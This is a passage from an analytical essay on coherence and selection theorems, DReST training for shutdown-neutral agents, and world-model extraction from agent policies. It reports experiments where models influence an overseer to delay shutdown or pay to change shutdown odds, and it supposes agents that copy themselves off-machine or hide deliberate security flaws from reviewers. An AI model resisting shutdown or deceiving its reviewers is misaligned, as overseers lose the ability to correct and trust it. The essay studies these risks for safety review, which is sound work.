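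Grace also imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something worse than the original $5 membership. An observer could invent a utility function that exactly these purchases maximize. But if the assistant is driven by a wish for its user to have a good membership and more money, and it weighs the two differently from one choice to the next, it has a reason to change.

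Grace expects such changes to leave a system much as it was, but less conflicted and less wasteful. If it will trade ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start preferring one particular sequence of trades. A company that rotates between three chief executives with different plans spends much of its effort undoing its own work, and would make more progress on one plan if it kept any one of them. Grace therefore thinks that systems that become more coherent will usually become more goal-directed too, in the ordinary sense that Shah had in mind.

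This is a good answer to the triviality result, but it requires the system to have something like internal preferences, separate from its behaviour. Grace accepts that coherence arguments may not apply to a system without them, and says that nobody knows how strong the force towards coherence is. Humans still make the inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years.

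### Wentworth's programme

In 2021, John Wentworth proposed a research programme to find selection theorems for natural selection, machine learning and competition for profit. These theorems would show, among other things, what an agent's goals are about and how it represents the world. Researchers have since proved some results of this kind about world models and memory.

Wentworth treats coherence theorems as early, imperfect examples of selection theorems. They show that a strategy of the wrong form is worse than some other strategy, so one must add the claim that selection will favour the better one. He thinks the theorems fail to describe humans mainly because their implicit assumptions are too strong for real agents. Many of the theorems assume that the agent has no internal state, such as a memory of what it has turned down. Agents trained by reinforcement learning often have internal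 state, which can let them avoid losses while their preferences stay incomplete. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth adds that the theorems cover only outcomes on which the agent can bet, whereas human values seem to concern things that no one could settle a bet about, even in principle.

Shah thinks coherence arguments need a further assumption, for example that there is a resource like money which the agent doesn't value for its own sake. He doesn't oppose the programme.

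Wentworth also argues that selection produces an optimal design only if it can reach it, which requires that most small changes to the design don't ruin it. Suppose a model could remove an inconsistency only by changing two habits together, and changing either one alone would lower its reward. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that each tend to raise the reward, so it might leave the inconsistency in place even though a consistent model would earn more reward.

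### Four conditions

For training to remove an exploitable preference, at least four things have to be true:

- Situations that exploit the preference occur in training.
- The resulting loss lowers the reward.
- It lowers the reward by enough to shape the weights.
- The correction carries over to situations outside training.

The first condition is easier to meet for some inconsistencies than for others. Few mathematics or coding tasks include a trader who could exploit circular preferences among fruits. But a coding agent that replaces one software library with another and then switches back wastes time it needed for the task. Such losses are probably common in long tasks with limited budgets.

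The money-pump argument and machine learning differ on the second condition. A money pump makes an agent worse off by its own preferences, whereas in training the developer decides what earns reward. Suppose a model has circular preferences among three ways of laying out an answer, and the reward function gives all three the same score. The circular preferences then don't lower the model's reward. Training can also push a coherent model to change. Grace imagines an AI that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays. Its user has just refused to pay $13 for one, and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The user has a reason to change the AI, although its preferences contain no contradiction. So training pushes a model towards whatever the reward favours, and it produces consistency only where inconsistency lowers reward.

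A toy calculation with invented figures illustrates the third condition. Suppose a flaw costs 0.02 reward whenever a certain situation arises, and the situation arises in one training episode in 10,000. The average cost per episode is

0.02 × 1/10,000 = 0.000002.

Suppose also that rewards vary from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 0.3. The uncertainty in an average over n episodes is then about 0.3/√n. A developer comparing a flawed model with a corrected one by average score would need about 22.5 billion episodes to reduce that uncertainty to 0.000002.

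Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, has an advantage over this developer because an update made after an exploitable episode acts on what the model did in that episode. Among those episodes alone, the uncertainty falls to 0.02 after 225 of them, or about 2.25 million training episodes in all. Training on that many could be feasible, but the calculation assumes that the weights responsible for the flaw do little else. In a language model the same weights serve many purposes, and updates from the other 9,999 in every 10,000 episodes may push them in another direction. If a flaw does very little harm on average, training may therefore still remove it, but that is doubtful.

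The calculation also changes if many flaws have a common cause. If one careless habit produced 5,000 flaws like this one, the habit would reduce reward by 0.01 per episode, and training would be much more likely to correct it.

The fourth condition matters most to a safety reviewer. Training might remove the careless habit itself, or it might only teach the model to handle each type of task that came up. The two resulting models would have the same training record, but only the first would be consistent when it got an unexpected chance to switch off its monitoring. The theorems covered so far don't establish which model training produces.

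Common, wasteful inconsistencies probably meet all four conditions. Incomplete preferences are a harder case, because an agent with a preferential gap need not lose anything, and Thornley's example showed that closing a gap doesn't always reduce the agent's losses.

### When reward does not depend on outcomes

Coherence arguments usually assume that a system is rewarded for the value of the results it brings about. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, considers absolutist systems, which instead have duties, such as a duty not to kill, that no amount of good can outweigh. Such a system must still accept small risks of violating these duties, or it could never drive a car. Barrington therefore has it calculate how badly each act can be expected to violate its duties, round that score, and use expected value to choose among acts with the same rounded score.

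Such a system can't be described as maximizing expected value. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber comes up, firing will kill Amber, but not firing will lead to many other deaths. If an empty one comes up, firing will only frighten her. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives, and he treats a 1 per cent risk of killing as zero. So he fires, because he might save lives. Yet he wouldn't fire if he knew that the chamber was loaded, because of his duty, or if he knew that it was empty, because he would have no reason to frighten her. This violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which is related to the independence axiom. It also looks exploitable, since Ronnie might pay for the chance to fire and then pay to get out of it once he learned whether the chamber was loaded.

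Barrington argues that training wouldn't remove an exploitable refusal to take certain risks if the reward took account of risk as well as results. For example, a painkiller might cure a headache but have a 50 per cent chance of killing the patient. An ordinary system is rewarded when the drug works and severely penalised when it kills, while an absolutist system is penalised for prescribing the drug even when it works. If someone set up a situation to exploit the absolutist system's refusal to take such risks, giving up the refusal would lower its reward, so training wouldn't push it to do so. Another design uses one module to propose acts and a second to veto those with unacceptable risks. The first module would learn to put no value on proposals that the second will reject.

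I hesitate to call this point sound but limited, because it leaves so much unchanged that the system still learns to maximize expected reward.

The system's choices may still fit a utility function if we count the risk it took as part of the outcome, much as Allais's choices do if we count regret. But Barrington's training removes the pressure to put results above everything else, which is the part that matters for safety. Even this works only if the reward function detects unacceptable risks. When it misses one, the system is again rewarded for results alone, and Barrington accepts that an absolutist system would have a motive to find loopholes in its duties.

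Training rewards language models both for results and for how they reach them. A program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem rewards results, while a grader who reads the working and marks down a reckless step is at least partly rewarding the method. The pressure towards maximizing the value of results should therefore differ between training environments, even for a single model.

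### What can still change a finished model

Grace lists three ways coherence could affect a system: the system reforms itself, the process that produces it favours coherence, or coherent systems win in competition. For a language model, the process that produces it includes gradient descent and the developer's choice of which model to release, and these respond to different things.

Gradient descent responds to reward in training episodes, and it can correct a small flaw if the flaw comes up often enough. Developers see much more than the reward, including test results and user complaints, but they compare whole models and will miss most small differences. They also may not want the more coherent model, since a company might reasonably prefer one that defers to its users over one with firm preferences of its own. Competition between companies selects even less precisely, because customers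 also care about price and speed. Grace suspects that competition favours consistency mainly in how systems value the resources they need to survive.

Once a developer has fixed a model's weights, these three can no longer change the model, but they determine whether it stays in use and what its successor is like. A reviewer can still use them as evidence about the past by asking which inconsistencies reduced the model's reward and how often they occurred.

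A finished model could still change its behavior by revising itself. Grace describes this route in the most detail, but self-revision requires a system that can detect its own inconsistency, cares about it and can act on it. Grace also doubts whether a truly incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform. A language model with fixed weights could reason about its earlier choices during a conversation and adopt a rule for the rest of it, or save the rule to persistent memory. The change would last only as long as the model could read the rule and kept following it. A reviewer can test for this by showing a model two of its own inconsistent choices, then checking whether it settles on one and keeps to it in later tasks.

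### Training preferential gaps on purpose

If training inevitably produced complete preferences, attempts to train incomplete ones should fail. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) made such an attempt in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. Following Thornley's proposal, they wanted an agent with preferential gaps between futures that differ in when it shuts down, but with preferences between runs of the same length. They count an agent as preferring an option if it always chooses that option, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random.

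The agents moved around small grids collecting coins. In the main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. An ordinary reward would teach the agent to press the button every time.

Thornley and colleagues instead grouped the runs into series and reduced the reward for choosing the same length repeatedly. In run i of a series, a coin of value c earns

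λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, n is how often the agent has already chosen this length in the series, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most that the agent could have collected in a run of this length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has just chosen ten long runs in a row. In the eleventh, another long run multiplies its reward by 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, while a short run multiplies it by 0.9⁻⁵, or about 1.69.

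The agent can't remember its earlier runs or tell which one it is in, so it can't alternate between trajectory lengths. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible in the time available. They call the reward scheme DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories.

DReST training worked in the grids. A neutrality score of 0 means that the agent always chooses the same length, and 1 means an even split. DReST agents averaged 0.99, compared with 0.20 for agents trained on ordinary reward. DReST agents collected 90 per cent of the coins available for the length they had chosen, while agents trained on ordinary reward collected 94 per cent.

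An indifferent agent might also choose at random, but it would stop doing so if one option were improved. DReST agents showed a pattern that an indifferent agent couldn't. They chose a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1, but they chose at random between either of these and a short run with a coin worth 1. However, Thornley and colleagues trained a separate agent for each grid, so no single agent showed the whole pattern.

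An agent with complete preferences could also make the same choices. If it cared only about the *share* of the available coins it collected, it would be indifferent between the best short run and the best long run. So these agents have incomplete preferences if the outcomes are coins and run lengths, but not necessarily if we describe the outcomes differently.

### From grids to language models

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 with new designs. DReST agents scored about 0.75 on neutrality with one training algorithm and 0.77 with another, while agents trained on ordinary reward scored 0. The DReST agents were also 11 and 18 per cent better at collecting the coins available for their chosen length. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing randomly kept the agents from overfitting to the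 training grids.

They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the task. In a further test, the model could increase its expected reward by influencing a human overseer to delay its shutdown. A model trained on ordinary reward did so in 91 per cent of cases, and the DReST model in 47 per cent. This is a large drop, but 47 per cent is also roughly what one would expect if the model had only learned to choose between two options at random.

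A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, from June 2026, deals with this problem better. It uses two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and everyday tasks such as writing a policy memo. The models trained on choices with certain results, and the researchers then tested them on gambles. In one test question, a model drafting a speech has these options:

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
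|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
| Spend effort on changing the odds | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

A model that maximizes its expected score will change the odds. A neutral model should leave them alone, because changing them lowers the score no matter when shutdown comes. Thornley and colleagues had predicted that training on choices with guaranteed results would generalize to gambles like this. They liken an agent that fails to generalize this way to someone who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it.

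The prediction was partly right:

| | Qwen, before training | Qwen, after | Llama, before training | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality between run lengths | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Average probability of paying to change the odds | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Questions on which paying was the likelier choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

Both models moved below 50 per cent, whereas a model that had only become more random would have moved towards it. In control questions, Qwen favoured changing the odds when that also improved the score at each shutdown time, and was close to indifferent when the score stayed the same. Llama was reluctant even when changing the odds was better in every respect, so it may have learned a cruder rule, such as leaving shutdown alone. Neither model met the standard of never accepting a lower score to change the odds. If Qwen picked its answers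 according to these probabilities, it would still do so in about three cases out of ten. The questions were also multiple choice, which is very different from working for hours as an agent with real tools.

These experiments are good evidence that complete preferences are not inevitable. Training can produce stable random choice between outcomes that a model trained on ordinary reward would rank, and the pattern extends to new tasks. But the experiments give no reason to expect gaps in the preferences of a model that nobody trained to have them. Before DReST training, Qwen chose the longer run 99.5 per cent of the time.

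Keeping gaps may also reduce an agent's performance. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a neutral agent gives up performance whenever a longer run would let it achieve more. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers two, an agent that splits its choices evenly averages 1.5 coins, and an agent that always takes the long run gets 2. If the long run offers 100, the averages are 50.5 and 100. Both agents get the maximum score on the measure of usefulness in these studies, because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, and plan to test that claim.

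Thorstad's objection also gives a reason to doubt that a gap would last. Unlike the flaw in the toy calculation, the loss from the gap is large, directly lowers an ordinary reward, and arises whenever the agent can extend its run. Further training on ordinary reward would therefore tend to close the gap, and a developer choosing between models by their scores would tend to reject the neutral one. A reviewer whose safety case relies on such a gap would need to know how the model was trained after it acquired the gap, and to measure the gap again in the finished model.

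## Selection theorems proved about world models and memory

Training rewards performance, so we can ask what a model must contain to perform well. Researchers have recently proved several theorems about this for simplified agents. An agent that does well on enough tasks must have information about how its environment responds to its actions, and it may also have to remember what it has observed. These theorems all assume a given task, which limits what they can show about the agent's own goals.

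### Regret

Regret is the shortfall of a system's performance from the best possible performance on the same task. Suppose a repair robot succeeds at a job 72 per cent of the time, and the best possible strategy would succeed 80 per cent of the time. The theorems express the shortfall as a share of the best possible rate:

δ = 1 − 0.72/0.80 = 0.1.

A regret of 0 means no strategy would do better, and a regret of 1 means the agent always fails at something it could have achieved.

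A limit on regret requires a certain level of competence from an agent. Agents with circular or incomplete preferences can still meet it, so these theorems avoid the dispute over the axioms.

### How choices reveal a world model

The best-known result is in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). It concerns an agent in an environment with finitely many states. When the agent takes a given action in a given state, the environment moves to a given next state with probability P. The agent receives a goal, which is either a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, such as "get to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such lists.

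Suppose the agent's regret is at most δ on every goal with up to n sub-goals. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer who knows its policy can then calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Together these estimates make up a world model, because someone could use them to simulate the environment.

The proof describes how to extract the estimates. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 30 per cent of the time, and an observer doesn't know this figure. The observer gives the robot a goal with two branches, either of which is enough. The robot can ring its bell, then push the door 50 times and have it open at most 14 times, or it can flash its light, then push the door 50 times and have it open more than 14 times. This goal has 101 sub-goals, namely the signal, 50 pushes and 50 outcomes. The robot can't influence how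 often the door opens, so it does best by choosing the likelier branch. The observer can tell which branch it chose from its first action.

The observer repeats the question with other numbers in place of 14:

| Number in the question | Chance of at most that many openings | Chance of more |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 33% | 67% |
| 14 | 45% | 55% |
| 15 | 57% | 43% |
| 16 | 68% | 32% |

With a regret of at most 0.1, the robot can choose the less likely branch only if it is at least 90 per cent as likely as the other. The branches are not that close in any of these rows, so the robot must flash its light at 14 and ring its bell at 15. The observer concludes that the door opens about 15 times in 50, or 30 per cent of the time, without seeing anyone push it. With a regret of up to 0.5, the robot would still have to switch at 14, 15 or 16, giving an estimate between 28 and 32 per cent.

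The general bound is looser because it has to cover every case. With n = 101, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error is at most

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (100 × 0.9)) ≈ 0.075.

The bound shrinks as the agent's regret falls or as it handles longer goals. For any fixed regret below 1, the bound goes to zero as the goal length n grows. So an agent that often fails at very long tasks must still have accurate information about its environment, provided it always achieves at least some fixed fraction of the best possible success rate.

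The proof uses only some of the possible goals. In the example, about 50 questions are enough for each transition. Richens and colleagues infer that an agent trained on certain sets of simple tasks would, in principle, learn enough to pursue any well-defined objective in the same environment. This is relevant to Anthropic's argument that its training environments are too narrow to give models much direct incentive to seek power. A model trained on a set of narrow tasks could learn what it would need to know to seek power, even if none of the tasks gave it a reason to.

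### What the agent need not know

The bound is much less informative about rare events. If P is 0.001 and the other figures stay the same, the error is at most about 0.0047, which is nearly five times P. The questions about the door show why. If it opens once in 1,000 pushes, there is a 95 per cent chance that it will stay shut for all 50. The robot should bet that it will stay shut, and it should make the same bet if the true probability is zero or 1 in 200, so it can answer all these questions correctly without knowing whether the door ever opens.

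The bound falls to P itself only if the agent can handle goals with more than 2,200 sub-goals. Low regret on shorter tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model knows about rare events, such as a brief failure of its monitoring. The model may still know about them, because it may have learned more than its tasks required.

Agents that are competent only at one-step goals need not have a world model. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal policy for such goals implies no bounds on the transition probabilities. Suppose one button opens a door more often than another. The agent needs to know which button is better, but it will make the same choice whether the probabilities are 90 and 20 per cent or 3 and 2 per cent. Its policy is even consistent with the buttons being equally good, since either choice would then be optimal. With longer goals, the size of a probability matters because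 the agent has to weigh one uncertain sequence of events against another.

### Assumptions

The theorem assumes that:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in.
- The transition probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The agent has at least two possible actions, and its policy is deterministic.
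- The limit on regret holds for every goal in the range.

The goals also have no deadline, so the robot can take as long as it likes to return to the door between pushes.

A language model working on real tasks violates most of these assumptions. It sees only part of the world, its developers usually sample its output at random, and some of its actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. If its state is the text so far, it never returns to an earlier state. A reviewer also can't calculate its regret on a long software project without knowing how well the best possible strategy would do. The theorem makes it plausible that capable language models have extensive world models, but it doesn't prove that any of them do.

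Richens and colleagues show that an agent "contains" a world model in the sense that the model's information is present in the agent's policy. They say explicitly that this doesn't establish that the agent uses the information to plan. A long enough table of answers would also contain a world model in this sense, but it would need good answers for a very large range of goals, and whoever wrote it would have needed the same information.

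This is still more than a representation theorem provides. Richens and colleagues recover the environment's true probabilities, whereas the probabilities that Savage's theorem assigns to an agent may have nothing to do with the world. They also describe a variant that assumes only that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own world model. In that case, the same questions recover the agent's beliefs, whether or not they are true.

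### Experiments with agents that break the rules

Real agents may do very well on most goals and very badly on a few, and the theorem guarantees nothing if an agent's regret is 1 on even a single goal. Richens and colleagues tested whether the extraction works anyway. They randomly generated an environment with 20 states and five actions, each with at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents for each amount of training, using records of random behaviour. At every amount of training and every length of goal, the agents had a regret of 1 on some goals.

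The average error in the recovered probabilities was still fairly low:

| Maximum number of sub-goals | 500 steps of training | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

For scale, the five possible outcomes of an action have an average probability of 0.2. The estimates improved with better-trained agents and longer goals. Going beyond about 100 sub-goals made little difference, presumably because the estimates already reflected nearly everything the agents had learned.

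So the method can work on agents that violate its main assumption. But the experiments are weak evidence that capable agents in general must learn world models. The extraction method had access only to the agents' choices, but the agents were designed to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so there was certainly a model to find. A harder test would use agents that learned by trial and error with no built-in model.

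### Adapting to new environments

An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) is about adapting to changes in the environment rather than to new goals. Richens and colleagues describe it as showing that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model of its world. They argue that this kind of adaptation requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment.

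Suppose that whenever a robot turns up a boiler, the pressure rises and an alarm sounds within the same time step. To pursue any goal in this boiler room, the robot needs to know how often the two happen together. It doesn't need to know whether the pressure sets off the alarm unless someone disconnects the alarm.

After a language model is released, people give it new requests and use it in new settings. Good performance on many kinds of request in familiar settings is therefore weaker evidence about what the model has learned than good performance when the settings change.

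### Average regret and random choices

A limit on regret that must hold for every goal is hard to check and easy to violate. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces it with a limit on average regret and allows the agent to choose at random.

Nayebi treats each either-or question as a bet. If one branch has a 75 per cent chance of success and the other 25 per cent, an agent that always takes the worse branch has a regret of 1 − 25/75, or two thirds. An agent with a regret of 0.02 on this bet must choose the worse branch no more than 3 per cent of the time, since 0.02 divided by two thirds is 0.03. On a nearly even bet, choosing the worse branch adds almost no regret, so low regret is little evidence of what the agent knows.

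Combining many such bets, Nayebi proved that the average error in the recovered transition probabilities is at most

t/√n + δ̄/c,

plus a small remainder of order 1/n. Here n is the number of attempts, such as pushes of the door, and δ̄ is the average regret over the whole set of questions. The constants t and c depend on how one-sided a bet has to be before the proof relies on it. If the cut-off is 75 to 25, t is about 1.73 and c is two thirds. With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 0.02, the bound is

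1.73/100 + 0.02/0.667 ≈ 0.017 + 0.030 = 0.047.

More attempts would reduce the first term but not the second. An agent with a low average regret could also make all its mistakes on a few transitions. If the questions cover 1,000 transitions, an agent could have an average regret of 0.02 by being completely wrong about 20 of them and perfect on the rest. The agent would be much less dangerous than we would infer from its average if those 20 were about how to get round an oversight system, and more dangerous if they were about which of its actions hurt people.

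*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) keeps the limit on every goal but also allows random choices. The theorem then requires a regret below one half. Otherwise, an agent that knew nothing about the door could choose between the two branches by tossing a coin. The chances of the two branches add up to 1, so the agent would succeed half the time on every question and its regret would never exceed one half. Allowing random choices also weakens the guarantee. In the earlier case with 101 sub-goals, a regret of 0.1 and P = 0.5, the bound rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

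Cifuentes also showed that much simpler questions are enough for agents that don't choose at random. Each question asks the agent to choose between two sequences, such as the door opening on three pushes in a row and the door staying shut on eight. The error then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of 1/√n.

### When the agent cannot see everything

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must know if it sees only part of its environment. Cifuentes proved that the extraction still works if the goals refer to the true state of the world. This holds even when every state looks the same to the agent, because with unlimited time it can do as well as possible on these goals by moving at random after its first action. The only decision that requires knowledge is which branch to bet on, and the right choice depends on the true probability. The agent may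 then achieve its goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to things the agent can observe, it may not need the true probabilities.

In Nayebi's approach, each test specifies a series of actions and a possible result, and the agent bets on whether it would observe that result. An agent with low average regret must usually bet correctly when one outcome is clearly more likely. But we can't always infer from these bets how confident the agent should be.

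Nayebi proved that even an agent's perfect answers to a set of bets can leave its correct predictions undetermined. The proof uses an example of the following form. A sealed box contains a lamp that is either green or red and never changes. The chance of green is 60 per cent in one environment and 90 per cent in another. A well-informed agent bets on green in both, and its best answers to all other bets of this kind are also the same in both, so its answers do not determine which probability is correct.

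The solution is to offer the agent a choice between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that prefers green to a 70 per cent lottery but not to an 80 per cent one has revealed roughly what it expects, much as Savage's bettor did with the wheel. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ̄ on these choices, the mean squared error is at most

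2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

For ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, this is 0.0225, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.15. Nayebi suggests the method might be practical for advanced AI agents, because an experimenter can repeat it for any situation and any test without assuming much about how the environment works.

Even when the observer recovers every transition probability exactly, they don't settle what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a hidden coin toss determines whether a lamp lights. In one room, the lamp lights on heads whichever of two switches the agent presses. In another, it lights on heads if the agent presses the first switch and on tails if the agent presses the second. Each switch lights the lamp half the time in both rooms, so the transition probabilities are identical. But if the agent pressed the first switch and the lamp lit, pressing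 the second instead would also have lit it in the first room but not in the other.

### What the agent must remember

Nayebi's memory theorem concerns situations that look the same now but have different pasts. Suppose an agent is standing at a locked door. Earlier, a guard may have told it that the code had changed. If so, there is a 10 per cent chance that the old code will work, and otherwise there is a 90 per cent chance. An agent with no trace of the conversation has to bet the same way in both cases. It will be right half the time on average, when it could have been right 90 per cent of the time, so its regret is

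1 − 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.44.

In general, if the agent's memory confuses two histories that call for opposite, confident bets in a share q of tests, its average regret is at least q × c/2. In the door example c/2 is 0.44, so an agent that confused such histories in 10 per cent of tests would have an average regret of at least 0.044. An agent whose average regret is 0.01 can confuse them in at most about 2 per cent of tests.

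A language model can reread a conversation, so its "memory" would mean the distinctions its internal processing keeps when it chooses what to write. The theorem covers only distinctions that affect success on the tests. If success on many tasks depended on whether anyone was checking the work, a model with low regret on those tasks would have to keep track of whether anyone was. The theorem would not apply if success never depended on this, although the model might keep track of it anyway.

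Two further results of Nayebi's are more relevant to goals. In the first, the tests come from several regimes that the agent can't observe directly, and the right bet depends on the regime, so the agent's memory must track which regime it is in. Nayebi compares variables of this kind to emotions and bodily drives, because they would influence behaviour across many tasks. Such a variable is the closest thing to a motive in the theorem, but the resemblance is weak, because the variable records what kind of situation the agent is in, while the rule for scoring its bets still comes from outside.

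The second result is that two agents whose regret on the same tests approaches zero must have equivalent memories, provided that neither memory makes distinctions beyond those the tests require. A hidden goal, or a plan to act on it later, would probably need extra distinctions. If so, the theorem would not cover a model with such a goal, and a reviewer could not use it to rule out a hidden goal in one capable model by studying another.

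### How much a single goal requires

The theorems about general agents depend on the agent being able to achieve a wide range of goals. An agent with a narrower job needs to know less. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent that can carry out a set of instructions in ordinary language must have a partial world model. For example, a robot arm that can reliably pick up a block with nothing on top of it must be able to predict what happens when it does so, but it need not predict everything else that could happen on the table. In the paper's experiments with simulated tabletop tasks, restricting a language model's predictions to the relevant actions led to higher rewards than using it as a full world model.

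Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measured how much an optimal policy for a single reward function reveals. They consider policies that choose one fixed action in each state, and an observer who initially regards all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, there are 5²⁰ such policies. Harwood and colleagues proved that each one is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore provides

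log₂(5²⁰) = 20 × log₂ 5 ≈ 46 bits

of information. A full description of this environment would need 1,900 independent probabilities, each specified to some number of digits. So an agent can be perfect at one task while its policy contains very little information about its environment.

The figure of 46 bits is the same for every reward function that doesn't score all states equally. Under any such function, each policy was equally likely to turn out to be optimal, so an observer who initially knows nothing about the environment learns nothing about the reward function from seeing the policy.

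### Why the theorems do not reveal what an agent wants

In the theorems about general agents, the goal is an input. The observer asks the robot to bet on the door opening more than 14 times or at most 14 times, and the robot's policy takes that request and returns an action. The theorems assume the robot has low regret on every such request, which means it competently pursues whatever goal it is given. They therefore show what the agent must know, but not what it would do if nobody gave it a goal.

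These assumptions cannot settle the matter. For any agent that satisfies them, we can build a second agent that acts identically whenever it receives one of the goals in the range, but tries to copy itself to another computer when it receives no goal. Both agents have the same regret, and the extraction recovers the same world model from both, so a theorem that uses only regret on those goals cannot distinguish them.

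Beliefs are different because all the goals in the range depend on the same environment. If an agent has a false belief about the door, the mistake lowers its performance on some goal in the range. If the agent has a goal of its own that never changes how it handles the tests, that goal doesn't lower its performance, so selection for performance has no effect on it. Low regret is evidence against goals that would often interfere with the agent's assigned tasks, but an agent can perform perfectly and still have a goal that it would pursue only if it had an opportunity outside them.

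A selection theorem about goals would therefore need a further assumption, for example about which of many equally successful agents training tends to produce.

### Whether a recovered world model could help

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as one side of a triangle that connects an agent's policy, its goal and its world model. Given any two, there are methods for working out the third:

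| Given | Find | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and world model | Policy | Planning |
| Policy and world model | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Policy and goal | World model | Extraction by either-or questions |

When Levine's delivery drone put a pizza down on a highway, its behavior alone was not enough to show whether its map or its goal was at fault. We can infer that the map was wrong if we also know that the drone was trying to reach the customer. If we instead know that the map was right, we have reason to suspect the goal.

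This suggests a way to study a trained model's own goals. A reviewer could first assign the model many goals and use its choices to recover its world model. The reviewer could then observe its behaviour when it has more freedom and ask which goal would explain that behaviour, given the recovered world model. Richens and colleagues say their results point to new ways of inferring an agent's beliefs from its goals and behaviour, but they don't propose this second step.

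The method could help test one explanation for why the coding model sometimes leaves security flaws in its work, which is that it overlooks them. A reviewer could ask the model to choose between bets on whether a program it wrote will survive an attack and lotteries with known odds. If the model consistently bet that the program would fail, the reviewer would have good reason to doubt that it had overlooked the flaw.

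Knowing the model's beliefs would not be enough to identify its goal, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an observer who knows the environment and the whole policy. Richens and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning needs behaviour from several environments to fully determine the reward, even when the agent is optimal.

The first step also has a weakness. It relies on the model doing its best on the goals it receives, but the reviewer is doing the study because the model may have another goal. A model that wanted its security flaws to survive would have a reason to bet that the program was safe. The reviewer would then wrongly conclude that the model believed the program was safe, and would take the deliberate flaw for an honest mistake.

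## Tests of consistency in language models

Whether language models satisfy the premises of these theorems is partly an empirical question. Researchers have tried to answer it by giving models thousands of choices and checking whether the answers are consistent with each other. The answers usually fit a single ranking fairly well, and they fit better in more capable models. But the ranking can change with the format of the question, and so far it seems to have little effect on how well a model performs.

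### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Most later work responds to *Utility Engineering*. For that study, researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They asked each of 23 language models which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and in both orders, to estimate how likely the model was to choose each outcome.

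They then fitted a random-utility model, in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The language model chooses as if it drew a fresh utility for each outcome every time and took the higher, so

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a horse has an average utility of 1.0, a kayak has 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.32. The gap is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the language model should choose the horse about 77 per cent of the time.

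The researchers tested whether utilities fitted to a language model's choices in some pairs of outcomes predicted its choices in others. The predictions were more accurate for models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge. Cycles were also rarer in those models, and in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed one. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25 per cent of triples, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices among three outcomes are circular.

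Strictly speaking, a single cycle violates transitivity. Five hundred outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so a rate of 1 per cent would mean about 207,000 cycles. Many of these may involve outcomes that the model hardly distinguishes, and such cycles matter little.

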